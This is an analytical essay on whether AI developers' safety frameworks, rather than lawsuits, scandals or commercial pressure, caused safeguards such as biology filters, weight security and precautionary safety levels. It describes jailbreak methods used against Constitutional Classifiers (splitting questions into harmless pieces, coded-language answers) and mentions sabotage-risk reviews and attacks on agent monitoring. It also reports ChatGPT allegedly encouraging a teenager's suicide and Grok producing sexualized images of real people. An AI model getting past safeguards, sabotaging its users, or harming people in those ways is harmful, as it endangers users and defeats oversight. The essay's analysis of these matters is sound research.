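| Rules for pausing | OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to success | Nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment, eight for halting development | New in this form |

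Testing has become more elaborate and more regular. GPT-4's testers compared it with search engines on a set of questions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, METR describes trials that measured how much the model helped novices, a test of whether it could automate work towards acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions.

Outside reviewers have since examined more than the model itself. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly undermine the people or organizations using it. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. ARC had no comparable access inside OpenAI in 2023.

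The reports also cover more than they used to. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card covers a single model at launch. An Anthropic risk report from the period of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, also covers other models the company runs. It covers eight specific ways sabotage could cause harm, including sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions within major governments, and has a separate assessment of the automation of AI research.

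Weight security is the hardest practice to judge, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of it at eleven of the sixteen White House signatories by the end of 2024, but this may reflect secrecy more than weak security. The practice matters because a developer without good security can't choose when to release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI planned a gradual release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after it first gave people access to a hosted version.

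The entry for responsible officers also needs to be read with caution. Someone at OpenAI must have approved the launch of GPT-4, whether or not the public knew who. A publicly disclosed role with defined duties under a safety policy appears to be new.

Rules for pausing had one predecessor, in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. This promise depended on a rival's progress, whereas the first Preparedness Framework depended on OpenAI's own models. As OpenAI (2024) summarised it, the company would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical"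 for risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium", and would not train a model that remained "Critical".

### Would the safeguards have grown anyway?

Models became far more capable over the same years. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4's advice on weapons was often too vague to use. OpenAI later tested deep research, a system that carries out long investigations online. METR cites its finding that, before OpenAI added safeguards, the system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. Even a developer with no framework would have had much more reason to test and restrict a model in 2026 than in 2022.

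OpenAI's safety work was also growing before any framework existed. With GPT-2 it asked a few partners to study misuse, with GPT-3 it reviewed customers' applications, and with GPT-4 it brought in experts on weapons. If that trend had continued without the frameworks, they would explain only part of the growth since 2023, and perhaps none of it. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of it to them. Three models are too few to establish how steep the earlier trend was.

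Comparing earlier and later tests of GPT-4 partly avoids this problem. After publishing its framework, OpenAI reported a new study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, and cited it as an example of the framework in use. The study included tests of modified versions of the model, which ARC had been unable to make. GPT-4 was already on the market, so a jump in its capabilities does not explain the extra work. But OpenAI may have planned the study before it published the framework, or used GPT-4 as practice for the more capable models it was about to build.

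Growing danger explains the rules on pausing less well, because developers wrote the first ones before they thought they needed them. In March 2024, OpenAI said that even its most capable models were not especially risky by its own ratings, and that the GPT-4 study had found no significant added risk. A company that only reacted to new dangers would have had little reason at that point to promise not to deploy a future model. But conditions for pausing are part of the definition of a safety framework, so their appearance in 2023 shows only that the policies were new, not that any developer later paused because of them.

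The growth in published evidence may also exaggerate the growth in safety work. If a developer ran the same tests in 2022 and 2025 but described them only in 2025, the table would show an improvement. Publishing tests is useful because outsiders can then find mistakes in them, but it doesn't mean the developer is testing more.

A before-and-after comparison can also understate the frameworks' effect. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months and kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for seventeen months, although both were much less capable than GPT-4. After ChatGPT, developers had more to lose by waiting. If competition would otherwise have led them to cut their testing, a framework that kept testing at the same level had a real effect, even though the record would show no change.

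## What else could have produced the same safety practices?

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons before any developer had a safety framework, so something else must have prompted the tests. Developers with frameworks still face the same pressures from customers who want secure products, journalists who report failures, victims who sue, employees who object and officials who make requests. They also have their own reasons to stop thieves from copying their models.

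If one of these pressures fully explains a practice, the framework added nothing to it. But the pressures don't all favor the same practices.

| Rival cause | Practices it would explain | Practices it would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Data protection, security audits, filters on embarrassing output | Weapons tests |
| Fear of scandal | Quick fixes for harms that the public can see | Work on harms that have not happened yet |
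| Lawsuits | Warnings, parental controls, careful records | Safeguards against disasters too large for the developer to pay for |
| Insurance | Written procedures, logs, limits on risky uses | The same large disasters |
| Staff and recruitment | Safety research, large safety teams, public principles | Measures that managers oppose |
| Requests from officials | Tests on the subjects officials raise | Measures officials cannot check |
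| Protecting its own systems | Weight security, limits on staff access | Published test results, filters on customers' questions |

### Customers, insurers and thieves

Customer demand could account for much of a developer's ordinary security but very little of its work testing models for weapons risks. A bank that buys access to a model wants its data to stay private and its chatbot to be polite, but it loses little if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen. A drug company may even want fewer filters on biology. It is hard to tell how much customers influence security, because they and developers usually agree on security terms in private.

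Theft is a more direct threat to a developer, since anyone who steals the weights has the product. Yet Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen White House signatories an average of only 17% for weight security, against 53% for their commitments overall. Secrecy may explain some of that gap, since a company that protects its weights for its own benefit doesn't need to tell anyone. Developers have a financial reason to stop rivals from copying their models, but self-interest probably still leads to less security than the public needs, because a developer would suffer only part of the harm if a terrorist stole its model.

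Lawsuits have a similar limit, because a court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that removes the risk would be worth the money to the public but not to shareholders. Insurance would not solve this problem, since insurers normally cap what they pay. Lawsuits and insurance should therefore be more useful for compensating victims of ordinary harms than for preventing the disasters that frameworks address. Insurance is also the most speculative cause in the table, because it could plausibly shape a developer's procedures but there is little public evidence that it has.

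Staff can push for safeguards that shareholders would not pay for. A developer that wants to hire researchers who worry about catastrophic risk has a reason to fund safety work, and publishing a framework may help it recruit them. But managers can ignore their staff. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that safety teams at X, Musk's social media platform, repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X's users later made such images in huge numbers.

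The Post's anonymous sources also said that xAI's safety team, which was supposed to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. If that is right, xAI published a framework with far fewer safety staff than other adopters had.

### Teenagers and self-harm

Frameworks leave out many harms, and we can see what the other pressures achieve by looking at how the same companies handled those harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, does not track the risk that ChatGPT will encourage a user to commit suicide.

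In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. But on 26 August, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it promised parental controls and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) dates the launch of the controls to 29 September, about five weeks after the suit. They let parents limit how their children used ChatGPT and receive an alert if it detected signs of distress.

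OpenAI took longer to start estimating users' ages. It announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on 16 September and said it would treat users as under 18 when their age was in doubt. The rollout began on 20 January 2026, as Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*.

The lawsuit may not have caused all of this. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said that the work was already under way and that it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year. It had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but decided to do so sooner because of recent cases. By this account, the cases led OpenAI to announce its plans earlier but may have changed little else.

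Companies' statements about why they added safeguards will tend to make frameworks look more influential than lawsuits, regardless of which matters more. A company that credits its own framework looks responsible, but one that says it added a safeguard because of a lawsuit invites the question of why it hadn't done so earlier.

Commercial interest pushed developers both toward and away from safety practices. An internal OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025, later leaked, described time with real people as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. In August, OpenAI changed GPT-5 after users complained that it had lost its warmth. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) points out that the Raine suit, filed later that month, blamed that same warmth.

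Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI, although it is not among the twelve adopters and no safety framework required it to. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats, a large part of its main product, for users under 18 by 25 November. It was facing several lawsuits, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, over their chatbots' effects on children. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed the change at least partly to regulators' questions.

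A scandal can also change a company's safety practices without a lawsuit. After Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that seemed to allow "romantic or sensual" chats with children, Meta said that the examples were wrong and that it had removed them. It later announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters.

OpenAI's measurements give a hint of what a framework might add. In October 2025, the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which reports the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on sets of difficult conversations.

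| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Other mental health emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's standard safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, and the earlier model did fairly well on those subjects. It did much worse on the other two, which OpenAI added to the standard tests only with this update. The three sets of conversations may not be equally hard, and OpenAI wrote and graded the tests itself. But the pattern suggests that developers improve what they routinely measure, so a framework that makes a developer test for a danger could help even if the model never reaches a threshold.

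OpenAI adopted these tests without announcing a minimum score for release. It continued its work on long conversations for months, and in May 2026 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further safeguards for risks that emerge over time. By June, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a single California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

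The most important difference from the biological weapons case is timing. OpenAI and Character.AI made their biggest changes after families had blamed their products for deaths, whereas Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution. Lawsuits require a victim and scandals usually follow an event, so neither explains early action well. This is some evidence that the frameworks had an effect, though a developer might also act early because its models had become more capable or because officials were worried.

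### Grok's sexualized images

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many used it to undress women and children in the photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (New York Times, 2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

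xAI had a framework at the time, but the numerical thresholds that METR describes concern weapons knowledge and dishonesty, not sexual images. Its commercial interest also favored leaving the feature alone. Grok climbed to sixth place among free apps in Apple's US store, according to The Independent.

X first blamed its users and announced no fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. X's announcement came 16 days after the feature appeared and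 nine days after Ofcom first contacted the company.

So much happened in those nine days that we cannot tell from the dates alone whether reputation or law drove the response. The wording of X's announcement, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), is better evidence. The ban on editing photographs applied to every user, but X stopped people from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in countries where this was illegal. A company worried mainly about victims or its public image would have little reason to limit the restriction to those countries, so the law better explains that part of the response.

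The clearest example here of informal government pressure changing what a developer did also involves Ofcom. The UK's Online Safety Act did not let the regulator investigate illegal images that people made in the standalone Grok app, but Ofcom reported in October 2026 that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had restricted the app after the two had been in contact. xAI may also have wanted to avoid a stricter law, because the British government had said it would look at how to regulate chatbots.

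The restrictions did not work as well as the announcements implied. In early February, Reuters published a test in which nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves or colleagues. Grok still produced sexualized images, even when the reporters told it that the person had not consented (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). Public pressure led to an announcement within days, but a working safeguard took longer.

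The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the dangers of their own services, already obliged X to look for such risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had written three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. The duty achieved little while X decided what to assess. Safety frameworks have the same weakness, since developers choose which dangers to include.

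Investigations and publicity changed X's conduct before either Ofcom or the EU reached a verdict. Ofcom still had not decided by October 2026 whether X had broken the law, and the EU's investigation remained open in December. Persistence probably mattered. Ofcom kept asking questions, whereas the White House obtained companies' promises in 2023 but set up no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues later gave companies that had made those promises scores ranging from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI).

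### Safeguards that few customers want

If commercial and legal pressure fully explained developers' safety practices, developers would spend little on safeguards that annoy customers and prevent harms nobody has yet suffered. Filters on dangerous biology questions are the obvious case to check, because they have to find very rare users and can flag harmless ones in the process. OpenAI describes this difficulty in its work on mental health, explaining that when a disease is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

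Suppose one conversation in a million comes from someone who wants to build a biological weapon. A filter catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it stops nine of the ten would-be attackers and blocks about 10,000 legitimate users, some of them students and vaccine researchers. Those users may complain or switch to a competitor, but the people the filter protects will never know that it did.

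Suicidal users are far more common. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A safeguard for these users helps many identifiable people, whose families can sue if it fails.

Ordinary commercial pressure would therefore lead developers to build weak biology filters, or none. A developer that builds strong ones must have another reason, and its framework is an obvious candidate. But its leaders may also believe that the danger is real, or fear that one disaster would bring harsh regulation for the whole industry. The tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself had little commercial value either, and OpenAI arranged them nine months before it had a framework. The lack of a commercial motive therefore does not by itself show that a framework was responsible.

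### Reputation can be part of the effect

Reputation is a confounder if developers that care more about their public image are more likely both to publish a framework and to behave safely. But a framework can also affect behavior through reputation, because breaking a public promise looks worse than never having made one.

For example, suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping a safeguard, and there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out. If it has promised nothing, the bad press would cost it $200 million, an expected cost of $20 million, so it skips the safeguard. If it has promised the safeguard in a framework, the bad press would cost it $800 million, an expected cost of $80 million, so it builds the safeguard. In both cases the developer's only reason to build the safeguard is its reputation, yet the framework changes its decision.

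The result depends on whether anyone can check that the developer kept its promise. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the expected cost of breaking the promise would be only $40 million, and the developer would skip the safeguard anyway. A framework that relies on reputation therefore needs clear wording and outside scrutiny, and many current frameworks lack both.

Researchers who want to adjust for reputation as a confounder should measure it before a developer adopts a framework. If they instead adjust for how much bad press the developer would face today, they also remove the part of the framework's effect that works through the promise. In the example, they would compare the developer only with others that had $800 million to lose, and would conclude that the framework did nothing.

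Lawsuits can work in the same way. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company concealed serious safety risks while marketing ChatGPT to children and vulnerable people. In such cases, lawyers can compare what a company told the public with what it knew, and a published framework gives them more statements to quote. The company can protect itself by keeping its promises or by making fewer and vaguer ones.

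## Were stricter safeguards built because the frameworks required them?

Pressure from customers, lawsuits and bad press gives a developer little reason to build a strong filter for biology questions, but Anthropic built one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had applied that standard to a model. The company published its test results and described the new safeguards, and a senior employee later explained how the RSP had influenced the work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tightened safeguards as their models approached a threshold.

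### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests, where a poor result shows that a model is too weak to have reached the threshold, from rule-in tests, where a good result means it has probably crossed it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human volunteers.

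The most direct test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic defines "uplift" as a Claude group's score divided by the internet group's score.

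| Test | Anthropic's criteria | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | Up to 2.8 is acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems reasonable because the groups were so small. Each average had a margin of 13 points, so the true scores could have been 20% and 70%, for example, which would make the uplift 3.5.

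The other results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task when scored on the best of five attempts. On the weapons questions, it did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than two older models, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning trial, every participant made at least one critical mistake.

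Anthropic therefore could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Under the RSP's burden of proof, that uncertainty was enough to activate ASL-3.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 safeguards. Both of the model's virology scores were above the rule-out line, in the range where Anthropic's own criteria called for more evaluation. The company relied instead on the low uplift in the planning trial, which used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model, and on Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had to weigh this evidence because the thresholds alone did not determine which safeguards to use.

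Anthropic put its new filter only on Opus 4, because it could not rule out that this model had reached the threshold. This is useful evidence that it didn't build the filter mainly to improve its image, since it could then have put the filter on Sonnet 4 as well. But Opus 4 was also the more dangerous model, so a careful company without a framework might have done the same. The RSP also gave Anthropic a justification for leaving the filter off Sonnet 4, which saved computing costs.

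### Building before the results were in

Anthropic decided to prepare for ASL-3 before it had finished testing Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to be sufficient, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After launching it, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to start improving the protections early. The paper adds that Anthropic might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

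Anthropic acted before the RSP required it to, but this is only weak evidence about whether it would have acted without the RSP. A company might prepare early because it would have built the safeguard anyway, or because it expected the safeguard to become a condition of launch, and early preparation is about as likely in either case.

A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the new filter, is more informative. In it, the researchers wrote that they had done the work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments. The paper was published in January 2025, four months before the activation and sixteen months after the first RSP, so the policy came early enough to have caused the research. The footnote also shows that the researchers linked their project to the RSP a year before Anthropic cited the classifiers as one of the policy's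 successes.

### What ASL-3 added

Under ASL-2, Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, used automated detection to enforce its usage policy, and rewarded people who reported serious flaws. Under ASL-3, it added classifiers that monitored conversations with Opus 4 and could stop an answer partway through, and slower but more accurate software that reviewed conversations afterwards. Outside firms searched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic planned to retrain the classifiers against new jailbreaks within days or weeks. Vetted organizations could get exemptions for legitimate work.

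At launch, the new filter covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. In a test with simple harmful requests, Opus 4 gave slightly more harmful answers than Sonnet 3.7, partly because it was more capable in biology. Anthropic then reran the biology requests with the ASL-3 safeguards, which blocked every harmful answer.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expired automatically. Company devices blocked software that was not on an approved list. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, a measure it calls egress bandwidth control. If the weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and a thief could send out no more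 than 10 gigabytes an hour without setting off an alarm, copying the whole model would take more than eight days, during which the company might notice. The actual limits were preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them.

Most of these controls are weaker evidence for the RSP's influence than the biology filter. Anthropic describes many of them as established practice at other security-conscious organizations, and any company has a commercial reason to protect its main product. Anthropic had also discussed approval by a second person in July 2023, two months before the first RSP. The limits on outgoing data are stronger evidence, because they were more experimental and aimed specifically at preventing the theft of weights.

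The RSP may also have affected staffing. It estimated that ASL-3 security would probably require 5–10% of employees to work on security or related matters, and the figure at activation was 5.2%. Because that is so close to the minimum, Anthropic may have hired to meet the target, or it may have counted "security-adjacent" roles generously.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The filter on Opus 4 is based on what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category. The developers then vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks.

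In the first version, researchers trained two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the model's answer as it appears, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates

p(the complete answer is harmful | the answer so far).

If this probability rises above a set level, the system stops the answer. A lower level catches more attackers but also interrupts more students and researchers.

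Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The attackers had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody had got past the classifiers to obtain answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One person seemed to succeed, but only because an engineering fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

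The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team trained a more lenient version. In automated tests, a model with this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without it. The lenient version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the prototype, not this version. Anthropic acknowledged in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a bug bounty program had found one universal jailbreak.

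*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in coded language that a classifier could not understand without seeing the question. These attacks also made the model less useful. Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the drop varied so much, attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less.

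The team's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is less than half the rate, but an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce the cost, the team added a cheap first check that sends only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. In the latest version, the first check is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer:

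p(harmful) = σ(W·a + b).

Here a stands for those internal numbers, W and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Because the model has to compute a anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Averaging its scores over several consecutive tokens during training prevents one odd word from causing a whole answer to be flagged.

| | First version (2025) | Latest version (2026) |
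|---|---|---|
| Human attacks | Over 3,000 hours, on a stricter prototype | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks | None in the study; one in a bug bounty | None |
| Harmless users affected | 0.38% more refusals | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Computing cost | 23.7% extra | One fortieth of the exchange classifier's cost |

Cunningham and colleagues report compute use relative to their exchange classifier, not to the model it protects. If the older design added about 24% to compute use, the exchange classifier would have added about 36%, and the latest version would add about 1%. These estimates are rough because the systems protected different models.

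Commercial interest easily explains why Anthropic wanted a filter that was cheaper to run and annoyed fewer customers. But Anthropic could have avoided the full 23.7% overhead by having no filter at all. Its work on a cheaper filter suggests that it could not easily remove the filter, and the RSP is one plausible reason.

### An account from inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 as an adviser on its RSP and led the drafting of version 3.0. In February 2026 he wrote that, without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak for the weapons uses that the classifiers target.

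Part of his explanation is that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. But he attributes much of the effect to cooperation between departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that run Claude, keep their running costs low, and adjust those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers the classifiers had blocked by mistake and decide who should get an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers.

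The people involved had different managers and other priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the RSP gave them one declared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work. Otherwise, he thinks, some people would have prioritized the work and others would not, leaving protection weak. This is plausible, because an attacker needs a jailbreak to work on only one platform.

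Publishing the safeguards also seems to have restrained Anthropic. When the company later considered exemptions or changes to the classifiers, staff often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to its public ASL-3 report. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged, but did not rule out, changes that would increase risk.

Karnofsky's verdict on security is mixed. He credits the RSP with a concerted company-wide effort, faster growth in security capacity, more attention to weights, and much more work on limiting outgoing data. He considers the extra capacity good but is less sure about the rest. The focus on weights may have drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant, particularly whether it had to stop technically sophisticated employees who already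 had access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the less demanding interpretation even without the limits on outgoing data.

He also doubts whether stronger protection against jailbreaks was worth all the effort and priority it received. A framework can change what a company does without making the best use of its staff. The same people might have reduced risk more by protecting against moderate misuse on a wider range of subjects.

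### How far to trust it

Karnofsky helped invent these policies and works for the company whose conduct he describes. Someone in his position would probably give the RSP some credit even if it had changed little, so his overall conclusion should carry little weight with an outsider.

He was also defending a new version of the policy, 3.0, which dropped the implied promise to delay development until the required safeguards were in place. Karnofsky argues that most of the old RSP's force came from everyone knowing the company's goal, rather than from the threat of a pause. If he is right, Anthropic lost little by dropping the promise, so the argument is convenient for him, though it may still be true.

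His account is more credible because he says the RSP's security work was partly misdirected, which an employee who only wanted to promote the RSP would have had no reason to say. He also specifies which departments had to cooperate and why, and colleagues who remember it differently could contradict him. In their 2025 footnote, Sharma and colleagues support his account of why researchers chose the project, although they were Anthropic employees too.

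"Something very much like the RSP" could cover several alternatives. A firm instruction from the chief executive, with one person responsible for carrying it out, might have coordinated the departments just as well. But staff would not have worried about explaining changes to outsiders if the company had kept its plans private. Karnofsky's account is therefore clearer evidence for the value of a shared goal than for the value of publishing a framework. Anthropic also says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", so a less formal commitment might have been enough.

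Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and has criticized the emphasis on such policies, has tried to quantify the RSP's influence. In an exchange with Karnofsky, he first suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 had revolved around the RSP. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, saying that the RSP had provided an organizing framework for a lot of safety work, but that this did not mean the work would have made no sense without it.

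Habryka conceded that he had overstated the share and lowered it to about 15–20% of the work at Anthropic. He still credited the RSP with much of the effort on cybersecurity and communications, and with the priority given to particular safeguards. He thought most of the remaining safety work came from other ideas about AI risk and from judgments about which research was feasible and commercially useful.

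Habryka was arguing that people should have put more resources into campaigning for regulation, so a high estimate helped his case by making the RSP look like a lot of work. Karnofsky, who had more reason to praise the RSP, argued for a lower estimate. This suggests that Habryka's estimate is too high, but it doesn't confirm Karnofsky's. Habryka does not work at Anthropic, and his figure of 15–20% was a guess made without staff records or a clear definition of what counts as work.

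His estimate is compatible with Karnofsky's account, because the RSP could have prompted only a fifth of Anthropic's safety work but most of its protection against biological misuse. We also can't tell from the share of work how much the outcome changed, because the staff might have built most of the same safeguards without the RSP.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. Like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a second model examined them more closely.

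However, OpenAI had already put a monitor for biological and chemical risks on o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, although it had judged both models to be below High. The High designation therefore cannot explain why OpenAI built its first such monitor. The Preparedness Framework still could, because OpenAI expected its models to reach High soon and would then need working safeguards to launch them. Growing concern about the models themselves would explain the monitor equally well. OpenAI has published no account like Karnofsky's that would help an outsider choose between these explanations.

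In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The company already trained its models to refuse harmful requests and monitored them for misuse. The clearest addition was a program that gave verified security professionals easier access to sensitive capabilities. OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer this, since network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The framework better explains the restrictions on other users.

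Google DeepMind sets an alert below each of its capability thresholds so it has time to respond before a model crosses one. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks in 2025. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold itself, but decided to test for cyber capabilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an alert for CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind again took precautions before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

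The framework is a natural explanation for the extra testing, because alerts are meant to prompt a closer look. The case that it led to the safeguards is weaker, because Google DeepMind has said less than Anthropic about which protections it already had, and engineers who saw a model getting better at hacking might have strengthened its defenses even without a formal alert.

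## Did any framework delay, restrict or stop a release?

Anthropic could add its biology filter and still sell Claude Opus 4, but a developer that holds a model back loses time and sales. A delay or restriction caused by a framework would therefore be better evidence of the framework's influence than a filter. Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all have frameworks, disclosed at least nine decisions to delay or restrict a model.

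The table sorts the decisions into three classes. "Required" means the framework called for the decision, given what the developer had found. "Consistent" means the decision served the framework's aims, but the framework did not require it. "Other grounds" means the developer acted for reasons outside its framework. The cost column describes what the developer gave up, not an amount of money.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason | Commercial cost | Class |
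|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones its open-weight model | More safety tests | About three weeks | Consistent |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Its skill at hacking | No general sales of its best model | Other grounds |
| April 2026 | Meta delays Muse, a personal assistant | Security of the product | Several months without the product | Other grounds |
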